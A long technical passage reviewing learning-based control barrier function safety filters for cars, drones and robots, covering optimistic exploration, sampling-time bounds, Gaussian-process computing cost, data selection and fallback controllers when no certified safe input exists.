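The method therefore needs no prior estimate of how the inputs affect the system, but it still requires knowing what the actuators can achieve. For a car, an engineer may be able to get this from brake tests with the heaviest permitted load. The engineer could also use those results to build a prior model, which would make the preventive methods available too.

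### The cruise-control and quadrotor simulations

Capone and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations with Δt = 10⁻⁵ seconds. Both began with 10 data points, used only to fit the kernel's settings. They describe this as having no prior measurements, but on a real machine someone would have to collect those 10 points safely.

In the cruise-control simulation, the model started with no information about the car's dynamics, not even that driving faster closes the gap. The filter was often infeasible at first. Each burst of exploratory inputs sharply reduced the uncertainty, and after about 6 seconds the filter could find a safe input without further exploration. The value of h stayed above zero for the full 100 seconds.

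The remaining 94 seconds were not a hard test. The nominal controller commands 10(24 − v) newtons, which is only 100 N at 14 m/s, while resistance at that speed is 238 N. Without a filter, the car would settle at about 9.7 m/s. In the original version of the problem, the front car drives at 14 m/s, so the gap would eventually grow by itself. Lederer and colleagues used a gain of 2,000 instead of 10. The 2023 version notes that the car never reached the boundary and attributes this to exploration stopping once the filter works. The weak nominal controller may be an equally good explanation.

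The second simulation used a quadrotor drone whose thrust weakened near the ground. The model specified that velocity is the rate of change of position, but not how thrust and rotation commands affect the motion. One barrier function constrained the altitude, and another kept the drone within a given distance of a point. The algorithm alternated between the two when choosing exploratory inputs. The filter became feasible again after about 2 seconds, and the drone hovered in place for the rest of the 50-second simulation.

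The drone example shows that the idea can work with several inputs and two barriers, but the theorem covers only one barrier, and an input that is optimistic for altitude may push the drone out of its permitted area. The paper also allows an unrealistic thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, which in SI units is about 1,500 times gravity. At that limit, one exploratory period of 10⁻⁵ seconds changes the drone's speed by 0.15 m/s.

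The altitude barrier has a sign error that needs correcting before reuse. The printed formula is h = 10(p_z − 0.1v_z), where p_z is height and v_z is its rate of change. This restricts climbing and would count a drone falling fast near the ground as safe. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the intended protection.

In the 2023 version, the researchers explain that the theoretical number of measurements can be very conservative, and they simply set Δt to 10⁻⁵ seconds. Exploration at this rate was fast enough in both runs, but neither run tests the theorem itself.

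### Comparison with random inputs

The theorem shows that optimistic exploration is sufficient for safety, but other inputs might also work. Capone and colleagues therefore compared it with random exploration. They kept the rest of the algorithm the same but drew each exploratory input uniformly from the allowed set. Engineers often use random inputs to identify a system because such inputs vary enough to reveal the effect of every actuator.

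The researchers compared optimistic and random exploration by running 100 simulations of each system from random starting points in the safe set, and they repeated the comparison at several sampling rates. A run failed if h fell below zero (the paper's "positive value" is a sign error). Both methods failed in some runs at low sampling rates because the model received too little data in time. Optimistic exploration failed less often and needed fewer measurements than random exploration. Higher sampling rates reduced the amount of data needed, which the researchers attribute to the shorter delay between a measurement and the model update. The system moves less during a shorter delay, so the new data describe its current state better.

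The comparison supports optimistic exploration, but it does not separate the effect of an input's direction from that of its strength. Optimistic inputs favour the direction that might raise h, and they are also as strong as the limits allow. An input drawn uniformly between full braking and full throttle has, on average, one third of the squared size of a full-strength input, so it provides about one third as much information on the effect of force when drift uncertainty and noise are the same. A better baseline would choose at random between only two inputs, full braking and full throttle, because any remaining advantage of optimistic exploration would come from the direction.

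Even if a method has no failures in 100 independent runs, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### How bad control can get during exploration

Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 method avoids the unlimited test inputs of Castañeda and colleagues, but they object to its "arbitrarily poor control performance when gathering data". The algorithm supports this objection, because the robust filter stays as close as it can to the nominal command, while the exploratory step ignores that command. If the nominal controller commands a steady speed, exploration may still apply full braking, and only the input limits bound the difference.

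In both versions of their paper, Capone and colleagues respond to a related concern that exploratory inputs might strain the machine through high frequency or amplitude. They argue that the algorithm chooses the "optimistically safest input", so one can reasonably expect it not to cause damage. They also say they don't address control performance.

This argument is weak because the chosen input is the safest one only if the most favourable model is correct. In the example above, full throttle ranked equal to full braking, although its true effect was the worst of all the inputs. The barrier function h also measures only the gap and the speed, so an input can be excellent for h and still wear the brakes, overheat the motors or injure passengers.

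The objection is much weaker if Δt meets the theorem's condition, because all the exploration must then fit into the time the machine would take to use up its reserve at top speed. In the example of the car closing at 2 m/s, the exploration lasts at most 45 milliseconds in total, which a passenger would barely notice. The problem is serious for systems that sample more slowly than the theorem requires, or that explore on and off for several seconds, as in the cruise-control simulation.

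Real actuators also can't change their force instantly. If the braking force can change by 20,000 N per second, as in the earlier example, it changes by at most 0.2 N in a period of 10⁻⁵ seconds. The car can't apply full braking in that time, so the measurement is far less informative than the algorithm assumes. The designer should record the force the brakes actually delivered and restrict the exploratory choice to forces they can reach within the period.

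Capone and colleagues suggest, as a possible improvement, exploring before the filter becomes infeasible. A practical system can combine this with exploring afterward. The preventive trigger would handle normal driving with moderate test inputs, and optimistic exploration would take over only if the filter still ran out of certified inputs, for example after a sudden change in load. This works only if the model's error bound still covers the changed car. If the old data make the model wrong but leave its estimated uncertainty low, the optimistic bound is wrong too, and the controller may choose a harmful input and not learn fast enough to correct it.

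## Checking that data arrives and is processed in time

Capone and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that optimistic exploration restores a safe input in time if Δt, the time between one measurement and the next decision, is short enough. They compare the largest number of measurements the model could need with the shortest time in which the machine could reach the boundary.

### The timing argument

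Let S be the combined standard deviation of the state's predicted rates of change, and let L_h be the steepest slope of h. The error allowance for ḣ is then L_hβS. The proof has three steps.

1. Every exploratory measurement shows that the model was still uncertain. As the previous section derived, the error allowance for an exploratory input is at least ε/4, so S is at least ε/(4L_hβ).
2. The model can't stay that uncertain for long, because the information gain limits the sum of S² over all measurements. Let G be the maximum information gain added up over the state variables, and σₙ the measurement noise. Then the sum of S² is at most 2G/ln(1 + 1/σₙ²). The filter is therefore feasible everywhere in the safe set after at most ΔN_max measurements, where

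 ΔN_max > 32β²L_h²G / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σₙ²)).

3. Using up the safety margin takes time. The filter raises h whenever α(h) is below ε/2, so only exploration can take α(h) from ε/2 down to zero. If L_α is the steepest slope of α and L_ẋ is the highest speed at which the state can change, α(h) falls by at most L_αL_hL_ẋ per second. The machine therefore has to explore for at least ε/(2L_αL_hL_ẋ) seconds before it can leave the safe set.

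If the machine can take ΔN_max measurements in that time, the filter recovers before the time runs out. ΔN_max covers the whole run, so a machine that explores several separate times doesn't need more data in total.

### Correcting the printed condition

The proof requires

Δt < ε / (2L_αL_hL_ẋΔN_max).

The preprint by Capone and colleagues gives Δt > ε/(L_αL_hL_ẋΔN_max) instead. Taken literally, this would guarantee safety for a controller that takes one measurement an hour. The inequality should be reversed, since the discussion after the theorem calls for a high sampling frequency and the last line of the proof holds only if Δt is below the corrected limit. The preprint's condition also omits the factor of 2, which is needed because only ε/2 of the margin is available for exploration. Anyone using the proceedings version should check which form it gives.

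The 2023 version supports the corrected direction. When the filter fails, its algorithm sets Δt to the current h divided by the product of the steepest slope of h, the top speed of the state and the number of measurements still needed. Capone and colleagues also suggest triggering measurements by h instead of time. The controller divides the remaining h into one slice for each measurement it needs, and measures each time h enters a new slice. This saves measurements when h falls more slowly than the worst case.

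### A worked case

Take one state variable with a norm bound of 2.5, noise of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and an information gain of 10, and let ε and L_h equal 1. Then

β = 2.5 + 0.1√(2(10 + 1 + ln 20)) ≈ 3.03,

and ΔN_max ≈ 32 × 9.18 × 10/4.62 ≈ 640. If the product L_αL_hL_ẋ is 10, exploration may last 50 milliseconds, and Δt must be below about 8 × 10⁻⁵ seconds. The machine has to take nearly 13,000 measurements per second and process each one before the next decision.

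Halving ε quadruples the number of measurements needed and halves the time available for them, so Δt must be eight times shorter. In this case that means about 10⁻⁵ seconds, the value Capone and colleagues use in their simulations.

The information gain depends on the number of measurements, so a designer can't choose it freely. The designer can start with a trial value of ΔN_max, compute the gain for that many measurements, evaluate the right side of the formula, and repeat with larger trial values until the trial value exceeds the result. A gain of 10 is modest. With inputs between −1 and 1, even a model with only two unknown constants, one for the drift and one for the input's effect, each with prior variance ½, has a maximum gain of ln(1 + 50 × 640) ≈ 10.4 after 640 measurements.

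The formula also assumes that the prior variance is at most 1 for every allowed input. When force is measured in newtons, the term that grows with u² can easily push the variance above 1. If the largest prior variance is V, the designer should replace ln(1 + 1/σₙ²) with ln(1 + V/σₙ²)/V.

### A tighter count from the same proof

The published count is much larger than the argument requires. To bound the sum of S², the proof uses an inequality that is tight when the variance is near 1 but loose when it is small, and most of the count comes from measurements with a small variance. A designer can skip this step. If S is at least ε/(4L_hβ), each measurement adds at least

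½ ln(1 + ε²/(16L_h²β²σₙ²))

to the information gain, when the noise is the same for every state variable. Dividing G by this amount limits the number of measurements directly, and no assumption about the prior variance is necessary. In the worked case, each measurement adds at least 0.26, so 39 measurements are enough and Δt can be as long as 1.3 milliseconds.

The same calculation applies to the car from the previous section, with a mass of 3,000 kg, a force limit of 6,000 N, α(h) = h per second and ε = 0.5 m/s. Suppose the designer knows exactly how speed changes the gap and only has to learn the car's acceleration, with the same norm bound, noise and information gain as before. An error in acceleration then changes ḣ by 1.8 times as much, so 1.8 replaces L_h in the count. The reserve for exploration is 25 cm. If the car is closing the gap at 3 m/s inside this reserve, full throttle lowers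 h at 6.6 m/s and uses up the 25 cm in 38 milliseconds.

| | Worked case | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for exploration | 50 ms | 38 ms |
| Measurements, published formula | 640 | 8,200 |
| Longest Δt, published formula | 78 µs | 4.6 µs |
| Measurements, tighter formula | 39 | 390 |
| Longest Δt, tighter formula | 1.3 ms | 97 µs |

The tighter formula makes the sampling rate far more realistic, but it can't extend the 38 milliseconds. Brakes whose force builds up at 20,000 N per second would not even reach 800 N in that time. The designer of such a car would need a larger reserve (a larger ε) or would have to collect the data earlier.

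### Kernels for which the count is finite

ΔN_max appears on both sides of the equation that defines it, so the equation may have no solution. The right side grows with β² times the information gain, and β² grows in proportion to that gain. A solution is therefore certain only if the square of the information gain grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

For squared-exponential and linear kernels, the gain grows like a power of ln N, so a solution always exists. For rougher kernels, the gain can grow like N^ω, with ω > 0. Capone and colleagues show that the required number of measurements is then, up to logarithmic terms, a constant raised to the power 1/(1 − 2ω). If the constant is 1,000, the formula gives 1,000 measurements for ω = 0, a million for ω = 0.25 and 10¹⁵ for ω = 0.4. Their appendix introduces ω as any number from 0 up to 1, but the result holds only for ω below 0.5,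 where the exponent becomes undefined.

This matters for Matérn kernels, a common choice for functions that are less smooth than the squared-exponential kernel assumes. Their smoothness is set by a parameter ν, typically 3/2 or 5/2. When ν is small, a measurement gives little information about states even a short distance away, so the information gain grows faster. The growth also depends on the number of state variables d. The 2009 bandit paper gives ω = d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), which is about 0.55 for two state variables and ν = 5/2, just too high. Later, sharper bounds lower this to d/(2ν + d), or about 0.29. Under these bounds ν has to exceed d/2, so a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 works for up to four state variables but not for a drone with ten.

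If this test fails, the theorem gives no sampling time, but exploration may still end. A designer can often reduce d by removing state variables known not to matter, such as the gap in a model of the brakes.

### Rates of change from noisy positions

The theorem treats the noise σₙ as fixed, whatever the value of Δt. This is reasonable if a sensor measures the rate of change directly. Many machines instead measure positions and compute the rate from the difference between two readings. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ_p, the error in the rate has standard deviation √2 σ_p/Δt, which grows as Δt shrinks.

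With a position error of 1 mm, the error in the rate is:

| Time between readings | Error in the rate |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ s (the simulations) | 140 m/s |
| 78 µs (published formula) | 18 m/s |
| 1.3 ms (tighter formula) | 1.1 m/s |
| 14 ms | 0.1 m/s |

The worked case assumed an error of 0.1, which requires readings 14 milliseconds apart. Only three such measurements fit into the 50 milliseconds available. Sampling at the tighter formula's interval of 1.3 milliseconds would require a position sensor about eleven times more accurate.

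Sampling faster makes the problem worse if the model treats each difference as an independent measurement. The noise in each difference grows as 1/Δt, so the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy grows at least as 1/Δt², while the number that fits into the available time grows only as 1/Δt.

The errors of successive differences are correlated, because each reading enters one difference with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Most of the error therefore cancels when the differences are averaged, and averaging 100 successive differences gives the same result as a single difference over 100 periods. A designer can reduce the error by measuring over longer intervals, but the theorem assumes independent noise and doesn't cover models that use the correlation. A longer interval also introduces another error, because it gives the average rate over a period in which the state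 has moved. Smoothing the signal first has a similar drawback, because the delay it introduces counts towards Δt.

Differencing is even harder for the car's barrier, because ḣ depends on acceleration. If the speed sensor has an error of 0.01 m/s, a difference over the full 38 milliseconds gives the acceleration to within about 0.4 m/s², while full braking produces only 2 m/s². An accelerometer is better because it measures acceleration directly. Its noise also increases with the sampling rate, but typically only as the square root of the rate.

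Another option is to learn from the states themselves. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method that learns from trajectories observed at discrete times while keeping the system within safe regions. However, the method starts from a set of controls already known to be safe and gradually expands it, so it needs the kind of prior knowledge that Capone and colleagues set out to avoid.

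### A margin for the time between decisions

The timing argument also assumes that the filter updates the input continuously while it is feasible. A real controller holds each input for a sampling period T. An input that satisfies the constraint at the start of the period may violate it before the end because the state changes.

Lederer and colleagues handle this by adding a margin φT to the right-hand side of the safety constraint. The margin covers the largest possible change in the constraint during one period:

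φ = [(L₁ + L₂)ū + L₃](f̄ + ḡū).

The first bracket is an upper bound on how much the constraint can change per unit change in the state. L₁ applies to the error allowance for the input, L₂ to the input's estimated effect, and L₃ to everything else. ū is the input limit. The second bracket is an upper bound on how fast the state can change, using upper bounds f̄ and ḡ on the unknown functions f and g.

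The second bracket omits the known part of the dynamics, and a designer should add it. For the car, that part is the speed at which the gap closes. Without it, a car closing at 10 m/s could get a margin based only on its acceleration.

The cruise-control simulation shows roughly how large the margin is. It uses α(h) = 65h per second, a force limit of 20,000 N and an upper bound on g that allows an acceleration of 60 m/s². When the car follows at a steady speed, the part of the margin that comes from α alone keeps h above 2.06 × 60 × T. This is 1.2 m for T = 0.01 seconds and 1.2 cm for T = 0.0001 seconds, which fits the gaps in the simulations. The simulations probably didn't use the printed value of f̄, 49,000, because the formula would then keep the car about a kilometre from the boundary at T = 0.01 seconds.

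The margin grows with the square of the input limit, because a stronger input changes the constraint more and also moves the state faster. But the input limit can't be too low, since satisfying the stricter constraint takes extra force. T therefore has two upper bounds. One ensures that the margin fits within the slack at states where the input has little effect on h, and the other ensures that the actuators can supply the extra force elsewhere. The printed condition uses the larger bound, but the proof uses both, so T must be below the smaller one.

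The trigger for data collection also has to allow for the time between checks. In continuous time, it fires when the ratio of the estimated effect to its error allowance falls to 1 + ε. The sampled version fires at 1 + ε + γ, where γ is at least the largest possible drop in the ratio over one sampling period T. If the ratio falls by at most 2 per second and T is 0.01 seconds, γ must be at least 0.02.

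This change removes the gap between the trigger and the target. A test input is guaranteed to bring the ratio back only to 1 + ε + γ, the value at which the trigger fires, so the controller may need a new measurement at every step. A designer can restore the gap by aiming the test input at a higher ratio. Without the gap, the computer must be able to finish a model update in every period.

Capone and colleagues' theorem includes no margin of this kind. Their filter holds back ε/2, but the proof uses all of it to leave enough time for exploration. A sampled version of their method therefore needs an additional margin, and the assumed slack ε must be large enough to cover both.

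### The cost of updating the model

Training a GP on N measurements from scratch takes a number of operations proportional to N³, because the computer has to factorise an N × N matrix. Adding one measurement takes about N² operations if the computer has kept the factorisation. Predicting the mean then takes about N operations, but predicting the standard deviation takes about N², and the filter needs both at every step.

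In the worked case, the matrix for 640 measurements has about 410,000 entries. A computer that performs ten billion operations per second needs at least 41 microseconds to go through it once. An update followed by a prediction requires several passes, which together take longer than the 78 microseconds that the published formula allows. With 39 measurements, the matrix has only about 1,500 entries and the computing time is negligible.

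Data from a long run or earlier runs bring the problem back. *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) addresses it by keeping all the data but using only the few measurements at each step that best help the filter find a safe input at the current state.

### Selecting the measurements that matter

Knowing the effect of one input direction well is enough to make the filter feasible, so Choi and colleagues look for data on the direction w, which combines the inputs in proportion to their estimated effects on ḣ. For the car, w is braking.

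The ideal subset of M measurements would reduce the uncertainty along w as much as possible. Finding it would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations, so the researchers use a score instead. With k for the full kernel and k_u for the part of it that involves the inputs, measurement i gets the score

n_i = |k_u((x,w),(x_i,u_i))| / √k((x_i,u_i),(x_i,u_i)).

The score is high if the measurement was taken in a similar state with a strong input that pointed along w or directly against it. A measurement taken while coasting scores zero.

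Choosing the M measurements with the highest scores works badly because they are often nearly identical. In a two-dimensional test system with 180 measurements, this method picked measurements from one tight cluster. Increasing M from 5 to 20 hardly reduced the uncertainty, and the filter remained infeasible.

The full algorithm avoids such copies:

1. Before the run, it marks every pair of measurements whose correlation under the kernel is at least a chosen threshold r.
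2. At each control step, it computes the score of every measurement.
3. It selects the measurement with the highest score and removes all measurements that are marked as too similar to it.
4. It repeats step 3 until it has M measurements, then fits the GP to them and solves the filter.

The selection takes about MN operations and the small GP about M³, so the total grows linearly with the size of the data set. Computing the direction w requires predicting the mean from all the data, which takes little computation if the weights have been calculated in advance. Otherwise, the algorithm can use the w from the previous step's subset. This option suits a controller that adds data during the run, because each new measurement then requires only one new row of similarity scores.

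The researchers prove that the selected data reduce the uncertainty by at least the sum of the squared scores multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 + r(M − 2)). This guarantee is weak for realistic settings. In the two-dimensional example, r was 0.95 and M was 20, so the factor is only 0.003. The bound explains why high scores and low similarity both help, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments. With 20 measurements selected in this way, the controller stabilised the test system. A standard approximation that summarised the data at 20 evenly spaced points often made the filter infeasible and failed to stabilise the system.

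### Results on a walking robot and a cart-pole

Choi and colleagues then tested the method on two larger systems, each with a target period of 25 milliseconds. The times below are means and standard deviations, and they include data selection, GP prediction and solving the filter.

| | Walking robot (simulated) | Cart-pole (hardware) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored measurements | 12,765 | 6,957 |
| Measurements used per step | 30 | 40 |
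| Time with all data | 238.3 ± 9.4 ms | 60.4 ± 4.1 ms |
| Time with selected data | 22.9 ± 4.4 ms | 11.8 ± 0.75 ms |

The walking robot had ten state variables and four motors, and its true mass and inertia were twice the assumed values. The filter enforced a stable gait instead of a safe set, but it had the same mathematical form. The robot fell during the fourteenth step with a controller based on the assumed model, but completed all fifteen with the one that used selected data. The average time of 22.9 milliseconds is close to the limit. A time only half a standard deviation above average misses the deadline, and if the times follow a normal distribution, almost a third of them do. Such delays matter on a real robot, even though they can be ignored in simulation.

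In the cart-pole experiment, a motor-driven cart had to swing a pole upright while staying within 35 cm of the centre of its track. With the manufacturer's model, the filter violated the safety constraint in several trials. With all the data, the computation took more than twice the available time, and the delay prevented the cart from swinging the pole up properly. With selected data, the cart stayed within its limits in all ten runs and balanced the pole within 20 seconds in six of them. The timing result is convincing, because 11.8 milliseconds leaves ample room for slow steps. The safety result is less certain, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

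The longer period also reduces the error from numerical differencing, which the researchers use to compute the barrier's rate of change. They treat this error as measurement noise. With readings 25 milliseconds apart, a 1 mm position error produces a speed error of only 0.06 m/s.

Both data sets came from earlier runs, so the experiments don't show whether the method is fast enough for learning during a run. When the filter is infeasible, the controller applies the allowed input with the highest pessimistic bound. This rule can leave the controller without informative data, as in the earlier example of the coasting car.

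Leaving out data makes the model less certain, so the filter can become infeasible even though the stored data contain a safe input. If the controller then explored, it would take a risk to collect information it already had. Choi and colleagues suggest adding measurements to the subset until the feasibility condition holds, although they kept M fixed in their experiments. A controller that combines data selection with exploration should do this first, and explore only if the filter is still infeasible when the subset reaches the largest size the computer can process within the period.

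The error bound must also hold for the selected subset. Choi and colleagues tuned β to cover 99 per cent of the errors in their training data, which doesn't guarantee coverage for every subset the algorithm might choose. The set-membership bounds of Lahr and colleagues avoid this problem, but a controller that computes rates by differencing must recalculate the noise limit whenever it changes Δt.

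## What to do when more data cannot restore feasibility

A filter can have an accurate model and still find no safe input. The brakes may be too weak, the barrier function may not suit the machine, or two safety rules may conflict. The machine may also reach the boundary before it can collect enough data. Each calls for a design change. Until the designer makes it, the controller needs a fallback, a rule for choosing an input when the filter can't certify one.

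### Finding the cause in the logs

At every step, the controller should log h, the best pessimistic and optimistic margins M₋ and M₊, the force each actuator delivered, and the predicted and measured ḣ. If there are several barriers, it should log each barrier's margin as well as the joint margin.

| Cause | What the logs show | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes or motors too weak | M₊ is negative, the actuators are at their limits, and the measured ḣ matches the prediction | Build the limits into h, or lower α |
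| Barrier unsuited to the machine | The estimated effect of every input on ḣ is close to zero, or the machine responds more weakly than the barrier assumes | Replace the barrier or recompute it |
| Constraints in conflict | Each barrier has a certified input, but the joint margin is negative | Rank the constraints |
| Too little time | M₋ rises with each measurement, but h reaches zero first | Shrink the safe set, or collect data earlier |

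A safety filter can remain feasible even when an actuator reaches its limit. Autenrieb and colleagues simulated an aircraft whose angle of attack had to stay below 0.24 radians while the controller commanded 0.39. The control surfaces reached their rate limits during fast manoeuvres, yet all 2,200 filter problems had a solution. The filter changed the command in 1,088 of them and kept the angle within the limit. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41 radians.

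### Building input limits into the barrier

Suppose the 3,000 kg car can brake with at most 3,000 N, the front car keeps a constant speed, and the model is exact. Full braking decelerates the car at 1 m/s² and raises ḣ by 1.8 m/s. If the closing speed starts at 6 m/s, h falls under full braking until the closing speed reaches 1.8 m/s, a total drop of 4.2²/2 ≈ 8.8 m. A car that starts with h = 4 m will therefore break the headway rule whatever it does.

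The designer can remove such states from the safe set by subtracting the unavoidable loss from h:

h_new = h − max(0, c − 1.8d)²/(2d),

where c is the closing speed and d the deceleration at full braking. Full braking never lowers h_new, so the filter always has an allowed input while h_new ≥ 0. If the car may weigh up to 3,600 kg, the designer has to use the smaller d of a fully loaded car, and the loss at 6 m/s rises to 12.2 m. Brake data can reduce this reserve to 8.8 m if the car turns out to weigh 3,000 kg, but no further.

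Lowering α is simpler and makes the filter intervene earlier. Let α(h) = ah, and suppose the car approaches at a steady 6 m/s until the filter starts to brake.

| a (per second) | Filter starts braking at | Highest force needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h = 6 m | 4,800 N |
| 0.25 | h = 24 m | 2,340 N |

With 3,000 N brakes, only the lower rate works. Raising α to 1.05 would let full braking pass the check at h = 4 m, but the car would still break the rule a moment later.

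Few machines have a formula as simple as the car's. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives a certificate for a whole region of states, within which a filter with limited inputs stays feasible. For nonlinear systems, one of the most general methods is the backup control barrier function, which computes the reserve by simulation:

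1. The designer finds a small backup set and a backup controller that keeps the machine inside it without exceeding the input limits.
2. At each step, the program simulates the backup controller from the current state for a fixed time T.
3. The current state counts as safe if the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends in the backup set.
4. The filter requires h to satisfy the barrier condition at points all along the simulated path, and it requires the end of the path to stay in the backup set.

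The backup controller's command keeps the machine in this enlarged safe set, so with suitable rate functions the filter always has an allowed input. The car's formula is a special case in which the backup controller applies full braking and h_new is the lowest value of h on the simulated path.

The enlarged set can be small if the backup controller is cautious. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a more aggressive controller to steer the simulated path towards the backup set, where the proven controller takes over. In simulation, three versions of the method all kept a quadrotor safe as it tried to land in a narrow space between walls. The quadrotor stopped well short of the landing point with the standard version, got closer with a separate aggressive controller, and reached it when the method also adjusted that controller's gains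 during the flight.

All three versions need an accurate model, because an error in the dynamics changes the simulated path. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to handle errors in the estimated state. A designer with a learned model can run the simulation for the worst case within the model bounds, as with the fully loaded car.

### A barrier that does not fit the machine

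If the estimated effect of every input on ḣ is close to zero, the machine probably needs a higher-order barrier, as with the fixed gap. A barrier can also be designed with a wrong parameter value, such as too low a mass. Its reserve is then too small, even if the filter has not yet failed.

Another kind of mismatch doesn't show up in any feasibility test. Choi (2025) points out in *When are safety filters safe?* that a filter can satisfy its constraint at every step while a state variable that the barrier ignores grows without limit. The designer should log every state variable that has to stay bounded and add a constraint for any that drifts.

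### Constraints in conflict

Suppose the car needs 0.6b − 2 ≥ 0 to stay behind the car in front, where b is the braking force in kilonewtons. A car close behind adds the condition 1.8 − 0.6b ≥ 0. Each condition can be met alone, but their left sides add up to −0.2 for every b, so no force can satisfy both.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses the general form of this test. Constraints that are linear in the input are compatible exactly when every non-negative weighted sum of them in which the inputs cancel leaves a non-negative constant. The paper also shows that upper and lower limits on every output are always compatible if a machine has as many inputs as outputs and can control each output independently. For instance, a designer can safely combine height and tilt limits if the drone's inputs control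 the two separately.

This result doesn't account for input limits, so compatible constraints can still be infeasible when the motors' output is limited. It also doesn't apply to the car between two others, because one wheel force can't control two gaps independently.

When constraints conflict, the designer must decide which one to relax. One method lets the filter violate each constraint by some amount, called a slack, and penalizes that slack. In the example, the two slacks must add up to 0.2 m/s. With equal quadratic penalties, the filter violates each constraint by about 0.1 m/s. If the penalty for the front car is 100 times higher, the filter violates that car's constraint by only 0.002 m/s.

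*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) sets these penalties high for a neighbour approaching fast and low for one far away. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) ranks three obstacles around a robot arm in a fixed order. The arm never hit the top-ranked obstacle, and any violations involved the other two. An ordinary filter sometimes let the arm touch higher-ranked obstacles. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) ranks two contradictory constraints for four-legged robots.

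A fixed ranking is easier to test and to explain after an accident. A ranking that depends on the state can protect against whichever danger is more urgent, but the designer should make the penalties change gradually, or the machine may jerk back and forth between two obstacles.

### Too little time

If M₋ is rising but h reaches zero first, the model is learning too late. The simplest fix is to run the filter with h − m in place of h, which reserves a margin m. In an earlier example, the braking force takes 0.34 seconds to build up to 6,870 N. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, h falls by at most 2 m in that time, so a margin of 2 m covers the delay. The measurements need a further margin. Lowering the speed limit or testing the brakes while the road is still clear also gives the car more time.

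### Relaxing the constraint with a penalty

The most common fallback adds a slack ξ to the filter itself:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + pξ² subject to μ − βσ ≥ −α(h) − ξ.

This problem always has a solution because ξ can be as large as necessary. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the resulting input may still be unsafe. The designer needs to know only the model, its error bound and a suitable penalty p.

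The quadratic penalty relaxes the constraint even when a safe input exists. In the example of the car that needs 3,330 N of braking force under an exact model, suppose the nominal controller coasts and force is measured in kilonewtons. With p = 1, the relaxed filter brakes with only 880 N and violates the constraint by 1.5 m/s. With p = 100, it brakes with 3,240 N and still violates the constraint by 0.05 m/s. A penalty proportional to ξ avoids this if p is large enough, and in this example any p above 11.1 gives the full 3,330 N. Alternatively, the controller can run the hard filter first and relax it only when M₋ is negative.

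The largest slack in the log, ξ_max, limits how far the machine can violate the constraint. If α(h) = ah, the error bound holds, and the machine starts inside the safe set, then h never falls below −ξ_max/a. For example, with a = 1 per second and a largest slack of 0.05 m/s, the car breaks the headway rule by at most 5 cm. ξ_max is known only after the run, so this limit is a check afterwards and not a guarantee in advance.

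### Choosing the least unsafe input

Choi and colleagues use a second program that drops the nominal command and picks the allowed input that attains M₋, the highest pessimistic bound. The program needs only the input limits and a valid error bound, and it always has a solution. It guarantees that no other allowed input has a better worst case at that moment, but it does not guarantee where the machine will be a second later.

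With an exact model, this is the input Autenrieb and colleagues use in their feasibility test. They also suggest it as a fallback when rounding errors prevent the program from verifying the filter's answer.

When the model is uncertain, the program can apply too small an input. In the braking example with a 6,000 N limit and βs_g = 0.7, it applies only 1,190 N because the effect of stronger braking is less certain. If the estimated effect is right, this misses the constraint by 1.3 m/s, while full braking would have satisfied it with 1.6 m/s to spare. The program is therefore a poor choice when the model is uncertain and the brakes are strong, though it is sensible when the model is accurate and the brakes are weak.

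### Switching to a backup controller

A backup controller can give a much stronger guarantee, because it comes with a set of states from which it keeps the machine safe for good. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use one to protect a machine while a neural network learns a task by trial and error. At each step, their shield does the following:

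1. It takes the learned policy's proposed input and predicts the next state with a GP.
2. It predicts the following states under the backup controller, up to N steps ahead. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that grows with the model's uncertainty.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and that the path ends in an invariant set, where the backup controller is known to keep the machine.
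4. If the check passes, it applies the proposed input. Otherwise it applies the backup controller's input.

The proof adds up a small failure probability for each step. It requires the machine to start in the invariant set and the GP's error bound to hold. The designer must also know the backup controller and its invariant set in advance, which is a strong requirement when the rest of the dynamics are unknown. In the most complex test, the backup controller came from linearising the simulator's own dynamics.

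The size of each ellipsoid limits the probability of crossing one flat boundary at one predicted step. A safe set with eight boundaries and a prediction of 100 steps has 800 possible crossings, so a designer reusing the method should divide the permitted failure probability among them. The paper also gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per step, but its overall bound of 98 per cent for a 200-step cart-pole task corresponds to 10⁻⁴ per step.

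In all ten tasks, the shielded controller had no safety violations at the end of training, averaged over five runs. In seven, its return matched or beat that of every other method that also ended with no violations. Violations did occur early in training, before the GP was well calibrated. A designer should therefore collect calibration data with the backup controller before letting the learned policy act.

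### Keeping the last feasible plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead instead of checking only the current rate of change. It works like this:

1. The filter searches for a sequence of N inputs whose first input is as close as possible to the nominal command. The predicted states must satisfy all constraints and end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe.
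2. It applies the first input and stores the rest.
3. If the filter finds no plan at the next step, it applies the next stored input.
4. When the stored inputs run out, the terminal controller takes over.

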